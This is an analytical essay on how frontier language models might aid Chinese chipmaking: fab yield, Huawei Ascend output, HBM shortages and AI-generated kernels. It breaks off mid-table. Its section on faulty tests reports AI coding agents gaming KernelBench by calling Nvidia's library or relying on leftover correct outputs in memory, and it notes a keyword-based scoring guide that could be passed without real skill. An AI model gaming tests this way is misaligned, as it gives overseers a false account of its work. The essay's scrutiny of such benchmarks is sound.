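Raising yield is largely a matter of finding which step caused a batch of wafers to come out badly. At 40 nm and older nodes, a batch goes through 200 to 500 steps, according to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*. At 16 nm and below it can go through 1,000 to 2,000, and a complete record of one batch can fill hundreds of gigabytes. A language model that could combine machine logs, defect images and old reports would save engineers a lot of searching.

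Researchers have started to build such systems. *SemiFA* (2026) describes agents that write failure reports and use messages from the fab's machines to look for a cause. *WaferSAGE* (2026) has a model examine a map of a wafer's defects and name the likely cause and the type of machine involved. Its training data is synthetic. Its scoring guide lists words that a correct answer must contain or avoid, so a model could score well without helping anyone repair a machine.

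*Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) is more cautious about the models themselves, arguing that general models lack sufficient knowledge of particular analysis methods and laboratory equipment, and that specialised ones are "still premature". Its agent makes up for this by searching databases and calling other programs, such as image classifiers.

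No fab appears to have published a measured yield gain from a language model. That is weak evidence against such gains, because a fab that found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

### What a sanctioned fab would still lack

A criminal case in South Korea gives some idea of what a language model's training data lacks. In December 2025, prosecutors in Seoul indicted ten people over Samsung memory technology that allegedly went to CXMT, the Chinese DRAM maker. Diep Anh (2025), in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*, reports that one former employee is accused of copying 600 process steps by hand. The notes included gas flow ratios and photoresist settings that had taken five years to develop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT*. TechSpot writes that prosecutors argue the information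 let CXMT skip much of the usual trial and error. *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* reports that CXMT declined to comment.

If the prosecutors are right, these details were worth stealing because they were not public, but CXMT still could not simply copy them. Wccftech's *Former Samsung Executives And Employees Charged For Leaking Billion-Dollar 10nm DRAM Tech* quotes prosecutors as saying that a former Samsung employee also "corrected and verified" the information. Two machines of the same type can behave slightly differently, and experienced staff often know how to adjust for this without having written it down. This knowledge is even harder for an AI model to learn than a secret recipe.

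A sanctioned fab may also have an unusual set of machines. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) observes that language models draft fluent process plans containing steps that the available machines can't carry out, or that would overheat or contaminate the wafer. It proposes combining the model with a program that enforces the fab's rules. This would catch impossible steps, but engineers would still need to find an alternative that works. Normally the machine's maker can help them. Lam's contest imitates a common arrangement in which the supplier finds settings that meet the chipmaker's targets. A fab that loses its supplier also loses the help of the supplier's engineers, and a good language model may be most useful to it in replacing that help.

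The time that wafers take limits how fast anyone can learn. Engineers can measure a single etched hole soon after the etch, but they only find out how it affects a working chip when the wafer has gone through all the later steps. If 1,500 steps take an hour and a half each, including the wait for a free machine, that is about three months. Let n be the number of rounds of experiments that have to follow one another, c the time a wafer spends in the fab and a the time engineers need to analyse the results. The total time is then

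T = n × (c + a)

Suppose a process needs six rounds of experiments, each with 13 weeks in the fab and three weeks of analysis, or 96 weeks in all. If a model reduces the analysis to one week, the total falls to 84 weeks. If it also helps engineers choose better experiments, so that four rounds are enough, the total falls to 56 weeks, a saving of 42%. Real fabs run many batches at once and test short sequences of steps separately, so they wait less than this. But the example suggests that avoiding a round of experiments saves much more time than analysing it faster.

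Finding a recipe in fewer trials doesn't make up for a missing machine. Lam checked before the contest that some recipes could meet the target. A fab with an unsuitable machine may be searching for a recipe that doesn't exist, or may need extra steps to get the same result, as China's SMIC does because it has no EUV machines. Better settings also raise only the yield, not the number of wafers. Raising the yield to 100% would give a fab 2.5 times as many working chips from the same wafers if it started at 40%, but only 1.25 times as many if it started at 80%.

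### Simulation and the fab's own data

A fab does not need published recipes if it can learn from its own records and replace some trials with simulation. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Lam, report the most striking results for this approach. They train a neural network to imitate the etching machine, then use it to train a much smaller network that works out the settings for a desired hole. The smaller network makes its final corrections on the machine itself. It met Lam's six targets after five rounds on the machine, which Gu and colleagues compare with 84 for the senior engineer and at least 20 for Lam's combination of engineer and algorithm.

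The comparison is too generous because the "machine" was another simulation, and the figures of 84 and 20 come from the 2023 paper, not from a new contest under the same conditions. The count of five rounds also leaves out the measurements needed to train the first network, which a fab starting on a new process doesn't have yet.

Studies that use real measurements give firmer but more modest support. *Knowledge-guided generative surrogate modeling for high-dimensional design optimization under scarce data* (2026) uses data from the development of a deep-hole etch much like Lam's and reports that predictions become more reliable when the model includes experts' knowledge of the process. An older study, *Analytics-statistics mixed training and its fitness to semisupervised manufacturing*, reduced the prediction error for another type of etch by adding results from a fairly simple physical simulation,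 even though those results were only partly correct. Neither method requires a language model. *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (2026) suggests that language models trained further on simulated process data could serve as a team of expert consultants, but the database for this is at an early stage.

These methods could plausibly save a sanctioned fab many trials on steps where it has a suitable machine and some data. They will save fewer in the last stage of tuning, where Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers will always need new measurements.

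Frontier access would probably add little to this kind of work. At least one of Lam's three optimisers came from open-source software. A fab can run an open-weight model on its own computers, as Li and colleagues did, but to use a foreign company's model it would have to send its process data to that company's servers. A frontier model might still be better at the early stage, where Lam's engineers beat the algorithms and broad knowledge matters most. Lam could test this by giving its simulator to a frontier model and an open-weight one and seeing whether either could replace the engineer up to point C.

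## Huawei's Ascend chips and what limits their number

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, and Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC to manufacture their processors. Frontier models could help Huawei design better chips and help SMIC raise its yield. In 2026, however, the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to limit production more than design or yield does, so this help would add fewer accelerators than it would if HBM were plentiful.

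### Estimates of output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million accelerators from Nvidia. It lists each source of memory and calculates how many chips that memory could equip.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
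| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI takes the 950PR figure, which is half of the total, from a news report of what Huawei intends to ship. The total matches another report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, but both reports may reflect the same company plan. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

Epoch AI compares chips by dividing each one's speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022. By this measure, Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei's is a little under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the range. Huawei's share of the world's new AI compute must be lower still, because Google, Amazon and AMD have accelerators too. China does better in installed capacity, probably because its data centres also hold many Nvidia chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the US had about five times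 China's AI supercomputing capacity in 2025.

Estimates for earlier years differ widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. US officials cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Some of the difference may be due to foreign-made dies, which an estimate of what Chinese factories can make would leave out. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for front companies that passed them to Huawei. Each 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for over 1.4 million chips.

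Huawei's statements fit the higher figures better. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), customers have deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of linked 910Cs. If each has the full 384 chips, that is more than 384,000 chips in total.

Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including those already in stock. The 950 also uses two processor dies, so that is enough for up to 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million. Patel and colleagues predicted fewer than a million chips unless Huawei obtained more foreign HBM. They thought Chinese HBM could support 250,000–300,000 chips, which agrees fairly closely with Epoch AI. They differ from Epoch AI mainly on stockpiles, smuggling and chips that don't need HBM.

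### Performance per chip

The Ascend 950DT does one petaflop of arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, about half as much as the H100. On 4-bit numbers it reaches 2 petaflops, while Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, with 4 terabytes a second for the 950DT and 8 for the B300. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 and $40,000, which would make the two chips equal in bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth matters when a model is generating text, because the chip then spends much of its time reading from memory.

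On this measure the 950 is weaker than the 910C, which it replaces. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 about 0.5. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the same decline in Huawei's published plans. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because SMIC can make them with fewer losses.

Huawei updated its roadmap in September 2026. The table combines figures from Epoch AI, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* and DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var* (2026), a Turkish report.

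| Chip | Planned for | 8-bit petaflops | 4-bit petaflops | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

The 970 should come between them, in 2028. Huawei now plans to release the 960DT three quarters earlier than it first announced. It also claims to have doubled the 960 series' performance, but the doubling applies only to the 960PR's speed on 4-bit numbers. The 8-bit speed has not changed.

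Nvidia's VR200, due at the end of 2026, does 35 petaflops on 4-bit numbers in training and 50 in inference. The Ascend 980 would still be slower three years later. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its Atlas 950 system is designed for up to 8,192 chips, and Epoch AI lists a successor with 15,488, planned for late 2027. The Atlas 950 that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips. Huawei admits that it can't make enough chips to meet demand in China.

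### Layered chips

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area and lets some signals travel a short distance between layers instead of along a long wire across the die.

The first folded product is a 2026 phone processor in which Huawei stacks only the most critical parts. Huawei reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre, 41% lower power and a 13% higher peak clock rate. Epoch AI points out that Huawei measured the power saving at a reduced voltage and clock rate, and the speed gain at full voltage, so a user can't have both at once.

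Accelerators are harder to stack because they are much larger and hotter. Epoch AI expects the first folded Ascend in 2030, while Nvidia plans to stack logic made on a far denser process in 2028. City News Service reports that the 970 and 980 will have a new "Tao" architecture. "Tao" probably refers to Tau Scaling, Huawei's broader programme for reducing the time chips spend moving and processing data, rather than to stacked logic.

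Stacking can also multiply losses. If a factory bonds two whole wafers without testing the dies first, a chip works only if both its layers do. At a defect rate that gives a phone chip a 70% yield, about half of the two-layer phone chips would work. An 800-square-millimetre AI die would have a yield of only 12%, and a stack of two would work about 1% of the time. Bonding only dies that have passed testing avoids most of this loss. But stacking uses two layers of silicon for one chip, so it doesn't increase the number of transistors a state gets from each wafer.

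### Lithography, wafers and yield

SMIC has no EUV machines, although CSIS heard from industry sources that ASML was ready to ship some to China in early 2020. It uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and gives more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030 and doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before then.

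Huawei's original roadmap had performance rising fourfold between the 950 and the 970, but SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser. If performance per transistor stayed the same, each 970 would need about 3.3 times as much processor silicon as a 950, and each wafer would provide only about 20% more computing power. A better architecture could improve on this, and frontier models might help Huawei design one.

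Sources give conflicting estimates of SMIC's capacity. CSIS put its 7 nm production at 20,000 wafers a month in early 2025, with a target of 50,000 by the end of the year. Patel and colleagues expected total capacity at 7 nm and below to reach 45,000 by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. But *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (Reuters, February 2026) gave a figure of less than 20,000 for all of China, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. Some of these figures may describe installed capacity and others actual output.

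For a time, SMIC had enough lithography machines but too few American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. The lack of inspection tools also held back its yield. According to CSIS, SMIC solved much of this problem by taking over equipment that other Chinese companies had bought legally, supposedly to make less advanced chips.

Huawei can't use all the resulting wafers for accelerators. It has access to up to 70% of SMIC's capacity, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. But Huawei also needs chips for phones and network equipment, and competitors such as Cambricon want wafers too.

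CSIS calculates that a wafer holds about 80 of the dies used in the 910C and that about 16 of them are fully functional, a yield of 20%. The *Financial Times* reported 40%, but CSIS's sources disputed that figure, which may include partly working dies. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* also gives a yield of about 20% for Cambricon's chips at SMIC. TSMC's yield was 41.5% when it began making Nvidia's 7 nm processors in 2020.

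The size of a die affects these figures a great deal. A standard approximation is

y = e^(−D × A)

where y is the yield, D the number of defects per square centimetre and A the area of the die. A yield of 20% on the 910C's 666-square-millimetre die implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, a 400-square-millimetre die like the 950's would have a yield of 38%. A wafer would also hold about 143 of these dies, so the number of working dies would rise from 16 to about 54, and the total area of working silicon would roughly double. The real gain is uncertain because SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process, which may have more defects. But the example shows that a designer can raise yield without any improvement at the foundry.

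SMIC also makes chips slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. The longer production time also lengthens each round of experiments on the manufacturing process.

### Memory, packaging and servicing

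Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues agree that HBM is the main limit on Ascend production. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 7 million of them in the month between the controls' announcement and the compliance deadline. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

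After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese producers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. In 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that Beijing also sees memory as the bottleneck, though Beijing may have asked only for what it thought it could get.

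Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even then, Chinese HBM would be enough for only about a million H100-equivalents a year, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got domestically, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's. A rougher and more optimistic calculation for 2030 gives 12–18 million H100-equivalents, still at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

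The 950PR avoids the shortage by using slower memory, probably similar to the kind in phones. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for running leading models at scale. Huawei intends to divide the work between two chips. The 950PR would read prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth, and the 950DT would write the replies.

Packaging destroys some chips that worked when they left the foundry. In early 2025, about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, according to CSIS. Each failure can waste two good dies and eight stacks of HBM, so a higher survival rate is valuable when memory is scarce. Raising the rate from 75% to 90% would give Huawei 20% more accelerators from the same HBM. MERICS notes that most of China's large packaging industry does simpler work, but many of the machines for stacking dies are outside the export controls. Packaging may therefore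 be one of the better places for a sanctioned state to use AI in process development.

Foreign machines also need spare parts, repairs and software updates. The House committee cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese factories have upgraded older ASML machines using second-hand components and outside engineers. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would prohibit servicing controlled machines in advanced Chinese factories. There seems to be no public estimate of how fast production would fall if servicing stopped. A frontier model could help local engineers find a fault, but they would still need the parts to repair it.

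### The dispute over chip controls

Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that the controls hold China back, although he concedes that they can only slow it down. He gives an example from before 2022. Huawei planned to have TSMC make a 7 nm accelerator in 2020, when Beijing was already telling government agencies and many state companies to replace foreign technology within three years. American restrictions delayed that substitution by cutting Huawei off from TSMC, and Nvidia kept the customers.

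Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the controls push Chinese companies to build alternatives faster. Nvidia would profit from selling to China, but others make a similar argument. American Affairs' *The Evolution of China’s Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* reports that American toolmakers were complaining in 2024 that the controls had given Chinese innovation a massive boost. In The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*, Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research says the restrictions are forcing China to "build an alternative stack". DeepSeek announced in 2026 that it had optimised a model for Huawei's chips for the first time, though two industry sources say it still trained the model on Nvidia's.

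MERICS supports part of each argument. It finds that the controls strengthened Beijing's belief that relying on foreign technology is dangerous, but also that weak domestic manufacturing holds back China's chip designers. China's programme is much older than the controls of October 2022, but spending has grown since then. The first phase of the main state chip fund began in 2014 with 139 billion yuan, and the second had 204 billion. The third, announced in 2024, has 340 billion, about as much as the first two combined. The figures don't show how much of that growth the controls caused.

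Separating controls on finished chips from controls on what Huawei needs to make its own resolves much of the disagreement. When Washington blocks Nvidia's accelerators, Huawei gains customers, whose money pays for expansion and whose engineers find faults in its software. Controls on HBM and chipmaking machines reduce the number of chips Huawei can make. In 2026 Huawei has more customers than it can supply, so controls on inputs probably have the larger effect on its current output. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM for all its processors, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. That supports Allen's view of the present, but Huang could still be right about the long run.

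Sales of Nvidia's H200 to China could test Huang's claim, since they should slow Huawei down if he is right. Washington began to consider export licences in January 2026, and the House committee cites reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach Chinese AI companies. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these chips would add computing power equal to about 45% of Huawei's output for the year. In April the US Commerce Secretary said that no sales had gone through.

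### What better yield or design would add

The formula given earlier for the number of accelerators can be extended to the computing power they provide in a year:

C = min(W × d × y, H ÷ h) × p × u

W is again the number of wafers, d the possible accelerators per wafer, y the yield, H the number of HBM stacks and h the stacks per accelerator. The new terms are p, the performance of each chip, and u, the share of that performance users get. The formula leaves out packaging, which would reduce all the results below by the same proportion.

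The example uses the 910C, because more of its figures are public.

| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| W | 120,000 wafers a year | Assumption |
| d | 40 | CSIS: 80 dies per wafer, two per chip |
| y | 30% or 50% | Assumption |
| H | 2 million stacks | Patel and colleagues, for Chinese HBM in 2026 |
| h | 8 | Implied by Patel and colleagues |
| p | 0.8 H100 | Implied by Epoch AI |
| u | 75% | Inferred from CSIS |

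The value of u is relative to an H100. CSIS relays a report that DeepSeek found the 910C to be about 60% as fast as an H100 in inference, which is 75% of 0.8. For training, u would probably be lower. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented.

With unlimited HBM, raising the yield from 30% to 50% adds 67% to output, because 50 ÷ 30 is 1.67. The next table shows output in H100-equivalents a year when memory is limited.

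| HBM supply | Output at 30% yield | Output at 50% yield | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 864,000 | 1,440,000 | 67% |
| 13 million stacks | 864,000 | 975,000 | 13% |
| 2 million stacks | 150,000 | 150,000 | None |

The middle row assumes that Huawei could use the whole foreign stockpile in one year. In the last row, Huawei relies on Chinese HBM alone, and memory limits output at any yield above about 5%. A higher yield wouldn't produce more 910Cs, but it would still free wafers for phone processors or for accelerators like the 950PR that don't need HBM. In that case, AI that raised the yield of CXMT's memory would be worth more than AI that raised SMIC's yield.

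A better design instead raises p, the performance of each chip, but only for chips made to the new design. Suppose a new Ascend is 20% faster, uses the same amount of memory and makes up half of the year's production. The total computing power produced that year rises by 10%, and the increase reaches 20% once the new chip has replaced the old one.

This gain is possible even when HBM is scarce. When memory limits production, output depends on how much computing power Huawei can pair with each gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte as Huawei's in 2026 and will have 9 times as much in 2028, so Huawei has room to improve. But more computing power per gigabyte requires more silicon in each chip, so SMIC's wafer supply could become the bottleneck. Extra arithmetic units also do nothing while a model waits for data from memory, so u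 would fall as p rises.

### How long the effects take

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes how AI could speed up its own development by writing better AI software, designing better chips or helping to build more chips. Each of these feedback loops produces more capable AI, which can then make further improvements. Developers can use better software almost immediately, but a better chip must first be manufactured. Increasing chip production takes longest because it requires new factories and machines.

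Huawei plans one Ascend generation a year, and each chip takes about eight months to make. If AI cut the design time from 18 months to 9, as OpenAI's models may have helped to do for the company's first chip, the first Ascends of a new design would arrive after about 17 months instead of 26. Expanding production takes longer. CXMT plans to expand its HBM production over three years, and China's target date for an extra 500,000 advanced wafers is 2030.

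Unlike the AI developers in Forethought's analysis, a recipient doesn't have to build better chips before it can use a better model, because the model comes from abroad. Its engineers could start work on a new accelerator as soon as the agreement took effect, and would get stronger models as the supplier released them. If the supplier ended the agreement after two years, the recipient might have one improved generation of chips and little of the new factory capacity, but it could have improved the software for its existing accelerators many times without waiting for SMIC or CXMT.

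## AI-written software for Huawei's chips

Language models, including Chinese open-weight ones, can now write working code for Ascend chips. The code is usually only somewhat faster than what users already have, and on the hardest operations it is on average no faster. A recipient state could benefit quickly, but only to a limited extent, and much of the benefit may not depend on access to frontier models.

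### Rated speed and useful speed

An accelerator's rated speed is its speed when every arithmetic unit works in every clock cycle. Real programs leave many units idle. Engineers use the term "utilisation" for the share of the rated speed that a program reaches.

Poor kernels lower utilisation because the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, argues that kernels determine how fast a chip runs a model, whatever the chip's peak speed. The compiler also matters because it turns a model into a sequence of kernels and can merge several steps into one, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Large models also run on many chips at once, and the chips have to stop and exchange results. If that exchange is slow, chips with faster kernels spend longer waiting for it.

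Nvidia released CUDA, its platform for programming its chips, in 2007. Researchers usually write new AI code for CUDA first, and much of it is public. A company that switches to another maker's chips has to find or write replacements for the CUDA code it relied on.

Huawei's counterpart is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). It includes a library of kernels, a compiler, and software for communication between chips. An adapter lets programs written in PyTorch, the most popular framework for AI models, use CANN's kernels. Engineers write new kernels in a language called Ascend C. They have to cut the data into pieces that fit in the chip's small internal memory, and time the transfers so that the next piece arrives while the chip works on the current one. The half of the program that divides up the data runs on an ordinary computer, and it must match the half that runs on the accelerator.

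*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes what moving to CANN can involve. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, on 16 Ascend 910 chips. This took twelve patches to the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. One defect silently corrupted the output when the model ran in two stages on different chips. Yu also turned off several features meant to make the models faster, because they caused errors. Kernels still crashed under load, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. One of the two services worked best with about four streams of requests, and its total output collapsed at six.

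Both models ran correctly in the end. They relied on some of the newest and least tested parts of the software, so simpler models would probably cause less trouble. Yu expects later versions to fix several of the defects. A coding model could probably have written many of the patches, since they changed readable source code. It would have had more difficulty with the crashes, which happened inside compiled kernels and produced little more than error codes.

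### Language models that write Ascend kernels

Language models have been trained on much less Ascend C than CUDA. Pan and colleagues cite tests in which models got at most 2.1% of Ascend kernels right on the first attempt, compared with 44–53% of CUDA kernels. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) tested seven models on 285 tasks across GPUs, Google's TPUs and Ascend chips, and also found large differences between platforms.

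Results improve a lot when researchers supply the missing knowledge and let the model test its code. *AscendCraft* (2026), partly from Huawei, has a model write each kernel in a simpler language and then translate it into Ascend C in stages. Of the resulting kernels, 46.2% were at least as fast as PyTorch's standard mode. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, EvoKernel, which reuses lessons from earlier tasks and raised the share of correct kernels from 11% to 83%.

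In *AgenticCANN*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence on open-weight models. They supplied DeepSeek-V4-Flash with examples of working kernels and notes on the hardware, including its memory limits. The system then compiled, checked and timed each attempt on an Ascend 910B. The table shows the share of attempts that worked and the speed relative to the baseline kernel.

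| Operation | Attempts that worked | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| GELU, applied to each number separately | 100% | 2.71 |
| LayerNorm, a rescaling step | 90% | 2.71 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling step | 100% | 1.41 |
| Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | 100% | 0.98 |
| Addition and RMSNorm in one kernel | 56% | 1.10 |
| Adding one vector to every row of a matrix | 0% | None |

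On simple operations like GELU, the notes raised the share of working attempts from 57% to 86%. An agent that could use tools throughout its work on GELU improved the kernel by only 0.04%, while one restricted to small changes after the first version improved it by 26% and used a twelfth as many tokens. The model did worse at combining steps into a single kernel, which saves the most memory traffic.

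Huawei's own system, CAKE, has the broadest reported results. It chooses among four ways of generating a kernel, tests the kernel on the chip and records what it learns in a shared wiki. Pan and colleagues tested it on 53 operations on the Ascend 950PR. The kernels passed all 1,060 public tests and 98.28% of 4,240 hidden ones, and on average ran 1.334 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch on Ascend. OpenAI reported a larger speedup of 1.5 to 1.8 times for selected kernels on its first chip, even though its baseline was expert-written code, which is harder to beat.

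CAKE scored lower on the hardest operations than on the easiest. A correct kernel gets 75 points if it matches the baseline's speed and 100 if it reaches the hardware's theoretical limit. In the public tests, CAKE averaged 86.9 on the easiest operations and 74.1 on the hardest, which include the attention kernels that large models depend on. In the hidden tests, its average on the hardest operations was 63.3. Some of those kernels gave wrong answers, but the average would still have been about 72 if the correct ones had matched the baseline's speed. The correct kernels were therefore slower, on average, than the code they would replace.

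Repeated attempts can still improve a poor first version. CAKE worked for 20 rounds on an operation from a DeepSeek design that had no official kernel. Using 1,037 calls to a language model, it made its own first kernel 1.87 times faster, but the result still took 12.6 times as long as the theoretical minimum, on average. The kernel also failed 12 of 20 tests when first submitted, because the test machine had a slightly different Ascend chip, which left the two halves of the program with mismatched internal memory layouts. CAKE fixed this in the final round.

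Kernels that engineers have already optimised are harder to improve. Gao and colleagues report that another agent, AscendOptimizer, sped up 127 existing operations by an average factor of 1.19. *AscendGYM* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, uses working kernels and data sizes from real AI workloads. It tested several leading models with common agent programs on 17 kernels, and about 70% of the model-program pairs achieved an average speed-up factor below 1.2.

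### Speed-ups from faulty tests

Some of the most impressive results in this field came from weak tests. KernelBench, a popular set of 250 tasks for Nvidia GPUs, once accepted programs that called Nvidia's library instead of doing the calculation themselves. Other programs did nothing and passed because the memory for their output still contained the correct answer from the reference program.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) measured how much such problems matter. Under the standard rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. The researchers then let PyTorch use TF32, a faster number format that Nvidia's chips support, and added hidden tests. GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed. The change of number format mainly affected problems with heavy arithmetic, about 21% of the total. In about 12% of problems, the hidden tests caught programs that worked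 only for the kind of input in the original tests. None of the seven models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6, beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty.

A kernel that compiles may still be wrong. *KernelBenchX* (2026) found that 64.2% of one agent's kernels for Nvidia GPUs compiled but only 10.8% were correct. The best system it tested got 30.7% right. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* that passing a test is evidence only for the cases the test covers.

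Huawei's results deserve more trust than the early KernelBench ones, because Gao and colleagues designed their benchmark to prevent these tricks. It runs each operation in a fresh process, blocks calls to existing kernels and keeps 80 test cases per operation hidden. CAKE did almost as well on the hidden cases as on the public ones, so it had not simply fitted its kernels to the public tests. However, much the same Huawei team wrote both the benchmark and CAKE. The published figures also take CAKE's best result for each operation from several versions of the benchmark, so a user who runs CAKE once should expect worse results.

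### Chinese models on Chinese chips

Chinese companies have adapted many models to run on domestic chips but have done much less training on those chips. Pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes more computing power than post-training, a shorter stage that teaches the model to follow instructions. In June 2026, Shen knew of no leading Chinese model pre-trained on domestic chips (*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*).

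Post-training has progressed further. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that a group including Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They updated all 1.6 trillion of its parameters, which requires far more calculation and communication between chips than running the model. This is good evidence that Huawei's software can handle a large training job, though Feng gives no utilisation figure and the model had already been pre-trained.

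It is unclear whether Zhipu AI trained GLM-5.3-Flash on domestic chips. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, presents the model as an example of such training. But Zhipu said only that the model "ran entirely" on 100,000 domestic chips during a stealth trial and processed 62 trillion tokens before its release. That sounds more like serving users under another name than training. China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June, so 62 trillion is about three hours of national use, which is plausible for a trial.

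Running a new model on domestic chips has become routine. More than ten Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, supported SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B on the day of its release in November 2026. Chen notes that after such "Day 0" support, engineers still have to optimise kernels, memory use and the division of work between chips. Day 0 support shows that customers can start testing a model, but it is little evidence of how fast the model runs.

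No public account seems to credit AI tools with any of this work. Huawei's engineers probably use something like CAKE, since the company developed it and has released it to others. But an analyst quoted by Chen attributes the faster adaptation to chipmakers and model developers working together before release. So announcements of fast adaptation are weak evidence that AI sped it up.

### From 30% to 40% utilisation

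Suppose a data centre runs 90,000 Ascends at 30% of their rated speed. If better software raises utilisation (u in the earlier formula for computing power) to 40%, the same chips do a third more work. The data centre can then do what would previously have taken 120,000 chips, without more factories or HBM. A one-third gain across Huawei's 2026 output, as estimated by Epoch AI, would add the equivalent of about 290,000 H100s.

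Software improvements also take effect sooner than new chips or factories. A data centre can install a better kernel as soon as it passes its tests, and can run it on chips sold in earlier years as well as new ones.

A third is a large gain, though, and kernels alone may not deliver it, because they take up only part of the running time. *KForge* (2026) warns that most benchmarks test kernels in isolation, which doesn't show how much faster a whole model runs in a production system. Amdahl's law applies here too. If better kernels run k times as fast and used to take up a fraction f of the time, utilisation rises from U to

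U ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ k)

The table applies this to a starting utilisation of 30%.

| Average kernel speed-up | Kernels take 60% of the time | Kernels take 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 (AscendOptimizer) | 33.2% | 35.0% |
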